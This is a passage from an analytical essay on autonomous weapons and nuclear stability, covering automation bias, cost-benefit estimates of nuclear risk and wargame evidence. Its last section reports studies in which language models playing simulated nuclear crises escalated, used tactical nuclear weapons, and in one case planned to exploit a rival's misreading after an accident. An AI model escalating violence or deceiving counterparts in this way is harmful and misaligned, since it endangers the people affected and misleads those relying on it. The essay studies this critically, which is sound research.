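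These figures are invented, but psychologists have observed the tendency they illustrate, called automation bias. Horowitz cites an experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues in which people with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse at a monitoring task than people without one. They missed events that the aid did not flag, and they followed its bad advice even when it contradicted their training and other indicators that were completely reliable.

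Training can reduce automation bias, and an army could keep an older system running as a check. Trinkunas and Lin go further and see little need to replace the hardwired systems and human operators of the Cold War, which they say worked well. That description is generous because the period had several false alarms of nuclear attack, though none led to a launch.

### Which states will take risks with AI?

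Horowitz has long seen both dangers and benefits in military autonomy. In *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), he, Paul Scharre and Alexander Velez-Green argued that machine speed and automation bias could increase the risk of unintended escalation. They also expected that autonomous systems, used properly, could make nuclear operations more reliable, prevent accidents and give leaders more time in a crisis. In his 2026 article, Horowitz tries to explain when the dangers are likely to outweigh the benefits.

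Its main prediction is that states confident in their second-strike capability are less likely to integrate AI in dangerous ways. A country whose submarines would survive any attack gains little from software that could launch missiles without human approval, and would risk an accident by using it. A country that fears a surprise attack would kill its leaders and destroy its missiles has more to gain from automation. Horowitz suggests that North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, might be tempted to automate.

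He acknowledges that there is hardly any evidence yet. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system that by most accounts would pass launch authority to local commanders if it detected a nuclear attack and got no answer from the General Staff. More recently, Russia has worked on Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone. By contrast, the American general in charge of nuclear bombers said in 2016 that he wanted a crew on board the new B-21.

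Russia's large nuclear arsenal makes it an awkward example for Horowitz. He attributes its interest in automation to its weak conventional forces, which make it rely more on nuclear ones. But he also expects autocracies to be more willing to automate because they distrust their own soldiers, and Russia is an autocracy. We cannot tell from one country which explanation is right.

Horowitz thinks the danger will also change over time. People may trust a new technology too much at first and too little after it disappoints them, before they learn what it can do. The first stage is the most dangerous, because armies may be enthusiastic enough to deploy software that still has serious faults. Mistrust can also be dangerous, because officers might ignore a good system that had correctly identified a false alarm. He compares them to leading Union generals in the American Civil War, who preferred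 familiar muzzle-loading rifles to better repeating ones.

Horowitz is less pessimistic than Altmann and Sauer, but his prediction makes their argument more worrying. His reasoning implies that a government will take more risks with automation if autonomous weapons make it doubt its second-strike forces, which may frighten its rivals into doing the same. Much of their disagreement is therefore about how easily drones could undermine a government's confidence in those forces.

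### Where each prediction should hold

Trinkunas and Lin's roundtable was pessimistic, but a 2019 special issue of the *Journal of Strategic Studies* found that the effects of new technologies were multiple, conditional and sometimes contradictory. The conclusions differ partly because the roundtable gave more weight to psychology, especially the mental shortcuts that leaders take when they are short of time. Both could be right if the effects depend on conditions and present conditions are bad.

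The war in Ukraine shows how the same technologies can encourage one country to attack and might deter another. *False Sense of Supremacy* (2023) argues that emerging technologies made Russia overconfident. Trinkunas and Lin hope that Ukraine's success with drones and other new weapons, which have effectively neutralised Russia's Black Sea Fleet, will make future aggressors hesitate. They will only hesitate if they know before the war how good the defender's weapons are. Governments can parade tanks but have reason to keep software secret, so autonomous weapons may deter less than their performance would justify.

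Altmann and Sauer's prediction should hold best where both rivals deploy autonomous weapons near each other and at least one has a small nuclear force that drones might find. They concede that their escalation mechanisms would not operate against an enemy without such weapons. India and Pakistan come fairly close to meeting these conditions. They share a border and have modest nuclear arsenals, and both used drones when they fought in May 2025. The risk would grow if swarms became cheaper than the defences against them, or if either government relied on new software before understanding its faults.

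The arguments that autonomous weapons stabilise deterrence should hold best where automatic defences can stop most of an attack and enough nuclear weapons would survive the rest. Short-range defences also help, because a rival can't mistake them for preparations to attack. The United States and Russia are closer to these conditions than India and Pakistan, because the first two have submarines that a swarm over an air base can't reach. China is somewhere in between. Its submarines have to pass through narrow waters that an enemy could watch, but it is building many more land-based missiles, which by Intriligator and Brito's reasoning could make a surprise attack less tempting.

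## Can the costs and benefits still be calculated?

A government deciding whether to buy or ban autonomous weapons has to weigh their effect on deterrence against the lives they might save in ordinary fighting. The simplest calculation leaves out deterrence. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, thinks robots could eventually kill fewer civilians than human soldiers. ASIS International's *Are Robot Soldiers More Ethical than Humans?* (2008) reports that he doubts they will ever be "perfectly ethical" but is convinced they can do better than people. It also cites a US Army survey in which soldiers who were stressed, angry or mourning colleagues were more likely to say they had mistreated civilians.

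A robot doesn't mourn or fear for its life, so it can hold its fire when a frightened soldier would shoot. Arkin imagines a robot aircraft that spares a tank at the entrance to a cemetery full of civilians and later attacks another tank in a remote place. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, he argues that such machines could reduce civilian deaths and property damage even if they still made mistakes. He also claims, in IEEE Spectrum's *Autonomous Robotic Weapons Could Reduce Civilian Casualties*, that there may then be a "moral imperative" to use them.

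Arkin would limit autonomous weapons to high-intensity wars between states and to specialised missions, such as clearing rooms or guarding the Korean demilitarised zone. He compares a robot with a soldier doing the same job in the same war. Amoroso and Tamburrini call this approach narrow consequentialism, because it counts only what happens on the battlefield. It works only if everything else stays equal, so that the same wars happen whether robots or soldiers fight them. Tamburrini's *On banning autonomous weapons systems* (2016) uses wide consequentialism, which drops that assumption and also counts the effects on peace and security.

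Amoroso and Tamburrini also shift the question from whether a robot should replace a soldier, as Arkin asks, to whether a global rule should permit or prohibit autonomous weapons. An army that buys a robot gets most of the benefit but shares the damage to stability with everyone else, so buying robots could make sense for each army and still be bad for all of them.

They conclude that the dangers outweigh the benefits, but they give no figures for either. One of their examples is also weaker than they suggest. They cite the American and British decisions not to attack Syria in 2013 as a case where voters and legislators restrained governments, and argue that this restraint depends on the risk to soldiers. But the planned strikes were limited and involved no ground troops, and many voters objected anyway, so some of that restraint would probably survive if machines did the fighting.

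### Aguirre's sum and Bogosian's reply

Aguirre puts figures on the wide calculation in *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons*. He cites estimates that the chance of a nuclear war between major powers over the next few decades is between 0.5 and 20 per cent, and he expects such a war to kill between 1 and 7 billion people in its first year. Multiplying the two ranges gives between 5 million and 1.4 billion expected deaths. If autonomous weapons raised the chance of nuclear war by a tenth, for example from 10 to 11 per cent, they would add between 500,000 and 140 million expected deaths. Aguirre rounds the higher figure to 150 million.

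Aguirre compares this with the number of soldiers the weapons would save. Suppose a war would kill N soldiers and has a probability p of leading to a nuclear war that kills M people. If machines replace the soldiers, they survive, but the probability of nuclear war rises to q. Expected deaths are N + pM with soldiers and qM with machines, so they are higher with machines if q − p is greater than N/M. Aguirre thinks N is in the tens of thousands at most. If N is 50,000 and a nuclear war would kill a billion people, using machines increases expected deaths once it raises the probability of nuclear war by more than 1 in 20,000.

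Bogosian replied in the comments under Aguirre's article. Instead of one war, he counted all the wars of the next three decades. About 87,000 people a year were dying in conflicts involving states, and if automation cut that by a quarter, it would save about 650,000 lives in thirty years. He accepted that a 10 per cent rise in the risk of nuclear war would still outweigh this, but thought 10 per cent was too pessimistic. He didn't need to concede this at the bottom of Aguirre's ranges, where the 500,000 additional deaths would be fewer than the 650,000 lives saved.

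Neither Bogosian nor Aguirre calculated the break-even point, the rise in nuclear risk that would exactly cancel Bogosian's saving of 650,000 lives. It equals 650,000 divided by the expected deaths from nuclear war. The middle row of the table uses a 10 per cent chance of nuclear war and 4 billion deaths, Bogosian's rough averages of Aguirre's ranges.

| | Chance of nuclear war | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths | Break-even rise, relative | Break-even rise, in percentage points |
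|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low end | 0.5% | 1 billion | 5 million | 13% | 0.065 |
| Middle | 10% | 4 billion | 400 million | 0.16% | 0.016 |
| High end | 20% | 7 billion | 1.4 billion | 0.05% | 0.009 |

At the low end, the weapons would save lives on balance unless they raised the risk of nuclear war by more than about an eighth. At the high end, a rise of one part in 2,000 would be too much. Bogosian eventually accepted that the risk of nuclear escalation seemed much more important than some of the direct effects he had counted.

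The relative thresholds differ by a factor of 280, but the percentage-point thresholds differ only by a factor of seven, because calculating them doesn't require the original chance of nuclear war. Two analysts who agree that the weapons would add a tenth of a percentage point to the risk don't have to agree on whether it was 0.5 or 20 per cent before. Using percentage points helps less if the weapons make every crisis somewhat more dangerous, because the number of points they add then depends on how dangerous crises already were.

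Other assumptions move the break-even point too. By most counts, the wars in Ethiopia and Ukraine pushed deaths in 2022 well above 87,000, and doubling that figure would double every threshold. The cut of a quarter is a guess, and it may be too high if many of the deaths occur in civil wars where neither side can afford such weapons. Bogosian notes that a nuclear war might spare cities. If it killed 10 million people, the weapons could raise the risk by up to 6.5 percentage points before they caused more deaths than they prevented. On the other hand, Aguirre leaves out everyone who would die after the first year.

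### Could anyone detect the change?

Nuclear-armed rivals have gone 77 years without a nuclear war since the Soviet Union tested its first nuclear weapon in 1949. If we treat each year as a trial, as in the earlier calculation for weapons tests, this record rules out only an annual risk above about 3.8 per cent, equivalent to about 69 per cent over thirty years. Aguirre's whole range is far below that. If the thirty-year risk had been 0.5 per cent all along, the chance of 77 years without nuclear war would have been 99 per cent. If it had been 20 per cent, the chance would still have been 56 per cent. The record therefore only slightly favours the lower figure.

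Detecting a change in the risk is much harder than estimating the risk itself. Suppose a researcher could observe many thirty-year histories, some with autonomous weapons and some without. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the risk from 0.5 to 0.565 per cent, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, she would need about 200,000 histories of each kind. At the high end of Aguirre's ranges, she would need almost 300 million of each. Even detecting a doubling of the risk from 10 to 20 per cent would take about 200 of each.

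Smaller incidents are common enough to count. NATO sent up fighters to meet Russian military aircraft more than 300 times in 2023. At that rate, it could record 1,000 encounters in a little over three years. With about 1,000 encounters from before autonomous aircraft were introduced and slightly more from after, a researcher could probably detect a 13 per cent rise in how often encounters happen.

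But a 13 per cent rise in encounters raises the risk of nuclear war by 13 per cent only if each encounter is as dangerous as before. Lin-Greenberg's wargame suggests that encounters may become less dangerous when an aircraft has no crew. Nobody can measure the chance that an encounter leads to nuclear war, because none has. A government that counts incidents could learn that something has changed at its borders, but not whether the change has passed the break-even point.

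### Five reasons for calling the sum impossible

Critics who call the calculation impossible may have several different problems in mind, and more data would cure some of them but not others.

The most obvious problem is that experts disagree about the probabilities. Aguirre's highest estimate of the chance of nuclear war is 40 times his lowest. Each expert can still do the calculation with her own figures, and comparing the results shows which disagreements affect the answer. Better data could also narrow disagreements about observable things, such as how often false alarms reach a head of state. Governments already have some of this data but keep it secret. The problem is mostly practical, though some disagreement will remain as long as nuclear war is too rare for anyone to measure its frequency.

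A rare catastrophe also dominates the sum. In the middle row of the table, the expected deaths from nuclear war are about 600 times the number of lives saved on the battlefield. An error of a fifth of one per cent in the nuclear estimate therefore outweighs all the lives Arkin hopes to save, and battlefield testing cannot reduce that error. Better evidence about nuclear war would help, but people would have to live through several nuclear wars to learn their frequency, so anyone who wants to rely on frequencies alone faces a limit in principle.

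The same imbalance makes the calculation easier in one way. If the effect on nuclear risk is large enough to outweigh everything else, an analyst needs to know only its direction. Anyone with good reason to believe that autonomous weapons would raise the risk by a net 1 per cent could ignore the battlefield in the middle and high cases. But the direction is also in dispute, because drones that hunt for missile launchers and guns that protect airfields have opposite effects on the risk.

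A forecast can become false because opponents read it and adapt. If a study finds that a swarm could destroy most of an air force's parked bombers, the air force has good reason to build shelters. In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas made a similar criticism of economic forecasting, arguing that patterns in past data may break down when a government changes its policy, because people change their behaviour in response. Even extensive records of how armies behaved before they faced autonomous weapons can't settle how they will behave afterwards.

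Adaptation limits, in principle, what we can extrapolate from the past, but some forecasts hold even when people adapt. Goalkeepers and penalty takers constantly study each other, yet about three quarters of professional penalties go in each year. Players can settle into this balance because they take thousands of penalties under the same rules. Nuclear-armed rivals have few serious crises in which to reach such a balance, and their weapons change from one crisis to the next.

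Researchers also cannot observe what would have happened without the weapons. If a war begins in 2035 after a firefight between drones, nobody will be able to check whether it would have begun anyway. Researchers can estimate local effects, for example by comparing borders where both sides have autonomous drones with similar borders where neither does. They would have to account for countries buying more weapons when they expect a war. Ukraine has a huge drone fleet because Russia invaded it, so a simple comparison would make drones look more dangerous than they are. But for a global nuclear war, there is no second world to use as a comparison, so more data cannot remove the problem.

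Correlated errors are the easiest of the five problems to fix. In the earlier example of 100 drones with the same software, there was a 1 in 100 chance that all of them would misidentify a truck. A planner who assumed their errors were independent would put the chance of ten or more such mistakes at about 1 in 13 million. Her calculation of the risk of war would then be badly wrong, but she could correct it once she knew about the shared software.

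Engineers can also reduce the danger by giving the drones different software. With four independently developed versions, each used by 25 drones, the chance that all 100 drones fail together falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100 million. The chance that at least one group fails rises to about 4 per cent, which may be worth accepting if a small incident is much less likely to start a war than a large one. In practice the versions would probably not be fully independent, because they would share some training data. Testing them on the same unusual targets would help show how similarly they behave.

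### Not knowing cuts both ways

If nobody can tell whether autonomous weapons make nuclear war more likely, the weapons might also make it less likely. By Aguirre's figures, cutting the risk by a tenth would save between 500,000 and 140 million expected lives. A defender of the weapons might argue that these possibilities cancel out, leaving only the lives saved on the battlefield to count.

The philosopher Hilary Greaves examined this kind of reasoning in *Cluelessness* (2016). Helping someone across a road could change the timing of other people's lives and eventually lead to the birth of a tyrant, but refusing to help could do the same, and nobody has reason to think either is more likely to. In such cases it is reasonable to treat the unknown effects as cancelling out. She distinguishes these cases from harder ones, where there are specific reasons on each side and no clear way to weigh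 them. Autonomous weapons are a harder case, since fast defences might discourage an attack and drones that find missile launchers might encourage one.

The two possibilities would also have to cancel almost exactly. Suppose there is an even chance that the weapons raise the risk of nuclear war by 10 per cent or lower it by 9.5 per cent. The average is a rise of 0.25 per cent, which is above the break-even point of 0.16 per cent in the middle row of the table. If the two figures were swapped, the nuclear effect would add to the battlefield saving.

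The effects of a ban can't be calculated either. It might prevent an arms race, or it might leave the countries that obey it weaker than a rival that cheats. Aguirre offers the Biological Weapons Convention as a model, but the Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons programme for years after joining it. The convention may still have made the world safer, since more countries might have built such weapons without it, but nobody can observe a world without the convention to check. So neither critics nor defenders of autonomous weapons can support their position by pointing out that the costs and benefits are impossible to calculate.

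### What a threshold can tell us

The break-even point can be useful even to someone who can't estimate the effect on nuclear risk. Suppose drones that track mobile missile launchers would save 10,000 lives in conventional wars over thirty years. If a nuclear war would kill 4 billion people, the drones do more harm than good once they raise its probability by more than 1 in 400,000. An official who can't say how much they would raise it may still think there is at least a 1 per cent chance that they would add a tenth of a percentage point, and no comparable chance that they would reduce the risk. The expected rise is then at least 1 in 100,000, which is four times the break-even point, so she doesn't need a better estimate to reject the drones.

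Almost any weapon could fail this test if we applied it literally. A gun that defends a ship against missiles might save 40 lives over the same period, so to pass, it could add no more than 1 in 100 million to the probability of nuclear war. Nobody could prove that the gun, or even the ship, stays below this limit. Bogosian makes a related point when he asks critics to compare autonomous weapons with hypersonic missiles and AI-enabled cyber weapons, which raise similar worries.

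The threshold is informative only if we have some reason to think that a weapon's effect is well above or below it. The drones could plausibly lead to nuclear war, because a rival might fear for its missiles. The gun has no obvious way of doing so and might even calm a crisis. Sorting weapons this way gives results close to Aguirre's proposal, which would prohibit small, cheap weapons that kill people and generally leave alone defences that target missiles and other unmanned objects.

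### Who has to prove what?

When neither side can prove its case, each may say that the burden of proof falls on the other. Zając (2024), in the journal *Ethics and Armed Forces*, divides that burden by subject. Supporters of autonomous weapons must show that the weapons can comply with the laws of war. He thinks each model should have to pass rigorous tests in realistic conditions, and he suspects that many machine-learning designs will fail. But to refute the claim that no autonomous weapon could ever comply, supporters need only one example, and he offers an unmanned fighter in airspace closed to civilian aircraft.

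For all other objections, including those about peace and stability, Zając places the burden of proof on people who want a ban. Governments have a duty to defend their citizens, and he expects reliable autonomous weapons to bring a large military advantage. He thinks critics haven't yet justified asking Ukraine, Taiwan or South Korea to accept the risk of giving that up. He considers their best argument to be that some autonomous weapons could threaten nuclear forces, but replies that preventing this doesn't require banning all autonomous weapons.

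In *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, published on the American Philosophical Association's blog, the philosopher Erich Riesen takes a similar view of the worry that safer wars will be more frequent. He writes that how far safety lowers the threshold for war is an empirical question, and that the objection lacks support unless critics show that autonomous weapons differ from earlier inventions that protected soldiers.

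Aguirre thinks the burden is instead on anyone who creates a new system for killing people to show that it complies with international law. He and Bogosian agree that people have a poor record of predicting the effects of new military technology. Bogosian concludes that warnings about escalation need careful checking, while Aguirre concludes that governments should be cautious about the weapons.

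If even a doubling of nuclear risk would take about 200 repetitions of history to detect, no one can ever prove statistically whether autonomous weapons have raised it by 1 per cent. Whichever side has to provide such proof, critics or supporters, will lose the dispute even if it is right. It would be fairer to ask both sides for evidence that can exist, such as tests of the weapons, records of incidents and a plausible account of how one step leads to the next.

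Zając's argument from national defence also has a weakness, because a military advantage helps a country only while its enemies lack it. If Ukraine and Russia both get better autonomous weapons, Ukraine may be no safer than before, even though it would have been in serious danger if it alone had gone without them. That danger is a strong reason for Ukraine not to give them up alone, but a weaker objection to a treaty that both sides would obey. Such a treaty would depend heavily on verification, which Altmann and Sauer's work on inspections suggests would be difficult.

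The two sides are closer in practice than this dispute suggests. Zając advises critics to concentrate on narrower objections, and Aguirre says that hardly anyone is calling for a ban on every autonomous weapon. A ban on autonomous weapons that hunt for nuclear forces would meet Zając's main objection to the nuclear argument, although governments would still have to agree on which weapons the ban covers.

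### Arguments that do not depend on the sum

Some people would oppose autonomous weapons even if the weapons were sure to save lives. The philosopher Peter Asaro argues that killing someone is arbitrary unless a person has made a considered decision to do it. Christof Heyns, a former UN expert on unlawful killings, argued that people facing death have a right to be treated as human beings, and that someone attacked by a machine has nobody to appeal to. As Amoroso and Tamburrini point out, these arguments apply only to attacks on people, not to a swarm that attacks uninhabited infrastructure.

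Zając replies that an attack which obeys the laws of war already respects enemy soldiers as much as anyone can while fighting them, and that showing them more mercy would endanger other people. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* proposes a test that a machine could in principle pass by behaving as a responsible soldier would. Under this test, an attack in a just war meets a basic standard of respect if it is militarily necessary, distinguishes soldiers from civilians, does not target civilians and minimises incidental harm to them.

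Some arguments for the weapons don't rely on adding up lives. Riesen starts from the philosopher Bradley Strawser's principle that a state fighting a just war should not expose its soldiers to unnecessary risk of death, and extends it to psychological harm and guilt. An army would then have a reason to use autonomous weapons that obeyed the laws of war only as well as piloted drones do, since fewer soldiers would have to live with having killed someone. But he accepts that strong enough reasons could outweigh this duty, and a serious danger of nuclear war would presumably be one.

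Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, defend autonomous weapons on the basis of what each civilian could reasonably accept. They use an example from the philosopher James Lenman to show why the total number of deaths isn't enough to judge a policy. Suppose 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, so 40 are expected to die. One policy halves everyone's risk, leaving 20 expected deaths. Another almost eliminates the risk for 19 million people but raises it fivefold for the remaining million, leaving 11. The second policy saves more lives, but the million people whose risk rises have good reason to object.

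Simpson and Müller argue that autonomous weapons must expose enemy civilians to less risk than an all-human army would, and that the risk must be as low as the technology allows. They compare the weapons to a dam above a valley that often floods. The dam might burst, which is a new danger for the villagers, but they should still welcome the dam if it makes them less likely to drown.

This argument doesn't require calculating a total, but it still has to account for second-order effects. Simpson and Müller compare the risks from military operations with and without robots, but a civilian's overall risk also depends on how often those operations happen. If the weapons made each war 20 per cent less dangerous for her but made wars 50 per cent more frequent, her overall risk would rise by 20 per cent. She could then reasonably object to the weapons, even without knowing how many lives they had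 saved elsewhere.

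## What have wargames and simulated crises shown?

Nobody can observe how often autonomous weapons would lead to war, so researchers simulate crises and watch what the players do. In a wargame, people take the roles of governments or commanders. They read a scenario and choose their moves, an umpire or a set of rules determines what happens, and they choose again. Lin-Greenberg's teams played a short wargame in which they had to respond to the loss of an American aircraft. Researchers now also run games in which language models play every role.

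### What a wargame can establish

A wargame can show that people might take a particular path to war, and why. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, describe wargames as a way to study human judgement under pressure and uncertainty. They consider the discussion after a game essential because they value the players' reasons as well as their moves. If experienced officers mistake a rival's routine patrol for an attack, the discussion may reveal which information misled them, and staff at a real headquarters can then watch for it.

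A wargame can't show how likely that path is. If one real crisis in 1,000 led to war, a perfectly realistic game would end peacefully 999 times out of 1,000, and hardly anyone can run a game that many times. Designers therefore choose scenarios that are likely to cause trouble. Crash-test laboratories similarly drive every car into a wall to learn what happens to the passengers, not to estimate how often drivers hit walls. A game also starts once the crisis has begun, so it can't show how often such crises arise.

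Heath (2023), in *Wargames Can't Tell Us How to Deter a Chinese Attack on Taiwan*, warns analysts not to reuse combat games to study deterrence or escalation control, because military and political questions require very different information. A game that accurately simulates how a swarm sinks ships may be no help in predicting whether a president would send the swarm.

Despite these limits, governments have few alternatives to wargames. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* argues that no current model can capture the whole nuclear command system during a real crisis, which makes exercises and wargames crucial.

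### Machine speed in a RAND wargame

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a report by Yuna Wong and eight colleagues on conventional crises and conflicts, describes the wargame most directly relevant to autonomous weapons. The players commanded autonomous systems and could change how much freedom the systems had. The systems' speed led to inadvertent escalation during the game, as one would expect from the arguments about flash wars.

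Wong and her colleagues call their report exploratory and recommend games with other scenarios. One game is very weak evidence of how often escalation occurs. Even if the same game with similar players escalated only 5 per cent of the time, there would be a 5 per cent chance of seeing escalation in a single play. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, the game's true escalation rate could therefore be anywhere from 5 to 100 per cent.

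Campaigners have been less careful in citing RAND's wargame. *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons* quotes the finding about speed without mentioning that the report was exploratory. It then adds RAND's statement that widespread autonomous systems "could lead to inadvertent escalation and crisis instability", as if both came from the same evidence. RAND lists the finding about speed as an insight from the game, but the statement about escalation as a broader implication for deterrence.

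The players also signalled how determined they were by giving their systems more or less autonomy. A government that has handed control to its weapons can't easily back down, like a driver in a game of chicken who has thrown away the steering wheel. But the signal works only if the rival can see it, and a rival may not be able to tell which mode a drone is in, so it could be much harder to send in a real crisis.

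The game also suggested that allies might not see a switch from crewed to uncrewed systems as a weaker commitment, although crewed systems seemed to deter better. This is mildly reassuring about Leys's scenario of robot sentries in Korea, though a real South Korean government would have more at stake than a player in a game.

RAND expects machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals of de-escalation. Burgess Laird, who co-wrote the report, explains why in *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020). If one side reduces its attacks to make room for talks, weapons programmed to exploit every tactical opportunity might treat the lull as a chance to advance. Laird also imagines NATO using autonomous swarms against Russian air defences in Kaliningrad around 2030, to help expel an invasion force from the Baltic states.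 Russia might see the attack as preparation for disarming its nuclear forces, which rely on some of the same radars and command posts.

These are arguments rather than results from the game, but a wargame could test the second. If several teams of Russia specialists received the same reports from Kaliningrad and none suspected an attack on the nuclear forces, Laird's scenario would look less plausible. If most did, NATO planners would have a reason to choose other targets, even without knowing the probability of nuclear war.

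### Language models in the players' seats

In July 2023 Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon was testing five language models as military planners in a simulated conflict. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, cite this as one reason to study how such models behave. In their own study they tested five models, including GPT-4. In each simulation one model controlled all eight imaginary countries, choosing for each from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. The researchers scored each action, giving far more points for violence than for posturing, and tracked the total over time. All five models escalated to some extent, often in sudden jumps, and in a few cases a country used nuclear weapons.

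The study had no human players, so it couldn't show whether people would have behaved better. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) made that comparison using a fictional crisis between the United States and China. Teams of national security experts (107 people in an early version, 214 in a later one) made two rounds of decisions, and language models simulated teams in the same position. The models and the experts agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions.

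They differed systematically on the rest, and the differences depended on which model the researchers used and what instructions they gave it. The simulated teams' aggressiveness and the number of actions they chose depended on whether the researchers asked a model to write out a discussion between the players or just to state what the team would do. The simulated discussions contained little real interaction, and the models could not reproduce the effects of the players' backgrounds and preferences.

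Developers have since replaced the models in both studies several times. The results remain useful as a warning about method, because a small change in how someone asks the question can make the answer more or less warlike.

### Twenty-one nuclear crises

The most detailed recent study is *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) by Kenneth Payne, who works on strategy at King's College London. Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

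On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions described in words. Payne gave each action a number that the models could not see, from −95 for complete surrender, through 0 for a return to the starting positions, to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. The table shows how often each model reached four of the higher levels.

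| Share of its games in which the model reached each level | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear alerts and other signals (125) | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Use of tactical nuclear weapons (450) | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of strategic nuclear attack (850) | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war (1,000) | 0% | 7% | 14% |

At least one side used tactical, or battlefield, nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games. Nuclear threats seldom made the rival back down. After a move at one of the nuclear levels, the opponent reduced its own level only 25 per cent of the time. No model chose any of the eight conciliatory actions, even a minimal concession. Their mildest move was to return to the starting positions, which accounted for about 7 per cent of moves.

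The models reached all-out nuclear war three times, but only Gemini chose it, once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose something less extreme, and a rule about accidents turned it into all-out war. Under this rule, any nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of escalating one to three steps further than the player intended. Only that player knew it was an accident. Payne had good reason to include accidents, which have happened in real crises. But he chose their probability, so the number of all-out wars in his games depends partly on an assumption.

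Some models tried to take advantage of accidents. After one unintended escalation, Gemini wrote that its rival now probably overestimated its willingness to take risks, and that it would use this to secure its gains. A government could do the same after one of its autonomous weapons malfunctioned, which would give its rival another reason to doubt claims of malfunction.

### Did the rules reward escalation?

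Payne's result could reflect the rules of his game as well as the models. After each turn, territory shifted towards whichever side had escalated further, in proportion to the gap. A side won outright once its lead reached five points. The models could see the territorial score, and no condition for winning depended on the number of deaths. A losing model could therefore regain territory only by escalating further than its rival, and it lost more if it made a concession, unless the rival conceded at least as much. A player with no liking for nuclear weapons might also have used them simply to win.

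League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, got a very different result with a different game. Both work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons. They gave language models control of Red and Blue, two nuclear-armed countries with a long-standing border dispute. The models could set their own aims and write their own moves instead of choosing from a list. The crisis passed without war, although there were some nuclear demonstrations. When League and Dawson gave Red more tactical nuclear weapons, the two countries again avoided war, this time without the demonstrations.

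League and Dawson then told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and nuclear weapons were used. They suggest that the escalation in earlier studies may be due to the aims players were given rather than something in the models. They ran each version only a few times and say they can't tell whether the first two crises stayed peaceful because players could choose their moves freely or because they had no set goal.

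Panda and Reddie think the cause may be the text the models were trained on. Famous books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and much less has been written about how to end a nuclear crisis or accept defeat. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, since deterrence depends on rivals believing them. Officials express their doubts in private meetings, and transcripts of those meetings rarely become training data.

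Neither explanation is enough by itself. In one of Payne's scenarios, about the credibility of an alliance, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling. In the same scenario, Claude and Gemini threatened strategic attack within 16 turns. The rules were the same, and the three models had presumably been trained on many of the same books. Payne suspects that a later stage of training, in which people rate a model's answers, made GPT-5.2 more restrained, although he can't confirm this from outside the company.

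If the goal causes the escalation, a government that might use such a model can be careful about the goals it sets, though "resolve the dispute on our terms" is a fairly common goal for real governments. If the training causes it, more careful instructions may not help much.

### The same model under a deadline

GPT-5.2 was the most restrained of Payne's three models until he gave it a deadline. Twelve of the 21 games had a deadline, and the other nine were open-ended. Against the other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games and won six of the eight with a deadline. If the deadline made no difference and GPT-5.2 was going to win six of these twelve games anyway, the chance that all six wins would be in games with a deadline is about one in 33. With a deadline, the median of its highest escalation levels rose from 175, a nuclear show of strength, to 900, a level above the threat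 of strategic attack.

Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different stories, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed to the change in behaviour. But testing GPT-5.2 only in open-ended crises would have given a badly mistaken idea of how it would behave in crises with deadlines. This is the same problem as distribution shift in recognition software, except that the important change is a date in the instructions instead of snow or a camouflage net.

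The other models made this mistake during the games. In one crisis, GPT-5.2 had shown restraint for 18 turns. On the 19th, shortly before the deadline, Gemini noted this record and predicted a large conventional offensive, but GPT-5.2 chose a campaign of nuclear strikes. In another game, Claude was close to victory on the second-to-last turn and predicted that GPT-5.2 would go no further than a nuclear demonstration. GPT-5.2 threatened a strategic attack and won. A forecaster who always predicts more of the same will be right on nearly every turn of such a game, so high average accuracy is weak evidence that a forecaster can predict the decisive turn.

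A language model may give different answers to identical instructions because it usually chooses its words partly at random. Suppose a model recommends a nuclear strike in 2 per cent of identical runs. A tester who runs it ten times has about an 82 per cent chance of never seeing that recommendation, but an official who asks for advice only once in a crisis could still receive it. Payne's games changed the players or the scenario each time, so they don't show how much identical games would have differed.

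More runs would measure this variation but would not reveal a bias that every run shares. If a model used nuclear weapons in 600 of 1,000 runs, its true rate in that game would be between about 57 and 63 per cent. That estimate would not show how often, if ever, a human government in the same position would use them. League and Dawson therefore want researchers to compare models with an outside reference, such as human players or other models.

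Models can also be too predictable. When League and Dawson ran games set in the Napoleonic Wars, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game. The model seems to have been reproducing the historical record, which would make its advice poor in a crisis without a close precedent.

### Giving advice and choosing targets

These experiments tested language models that chose a country's actions. Most software in autonomous weapons has a much narrower task, such as identifying tanks in images, and doesn't use information about the wider crisis or its deadlines. Payne's figure of 95 per cent therefore can't be used to predict how often a loitering munition would start a war. Likewise, a program's accuracy at recognising tanks is no evidence that a language model would give good advice about whether to attack them.

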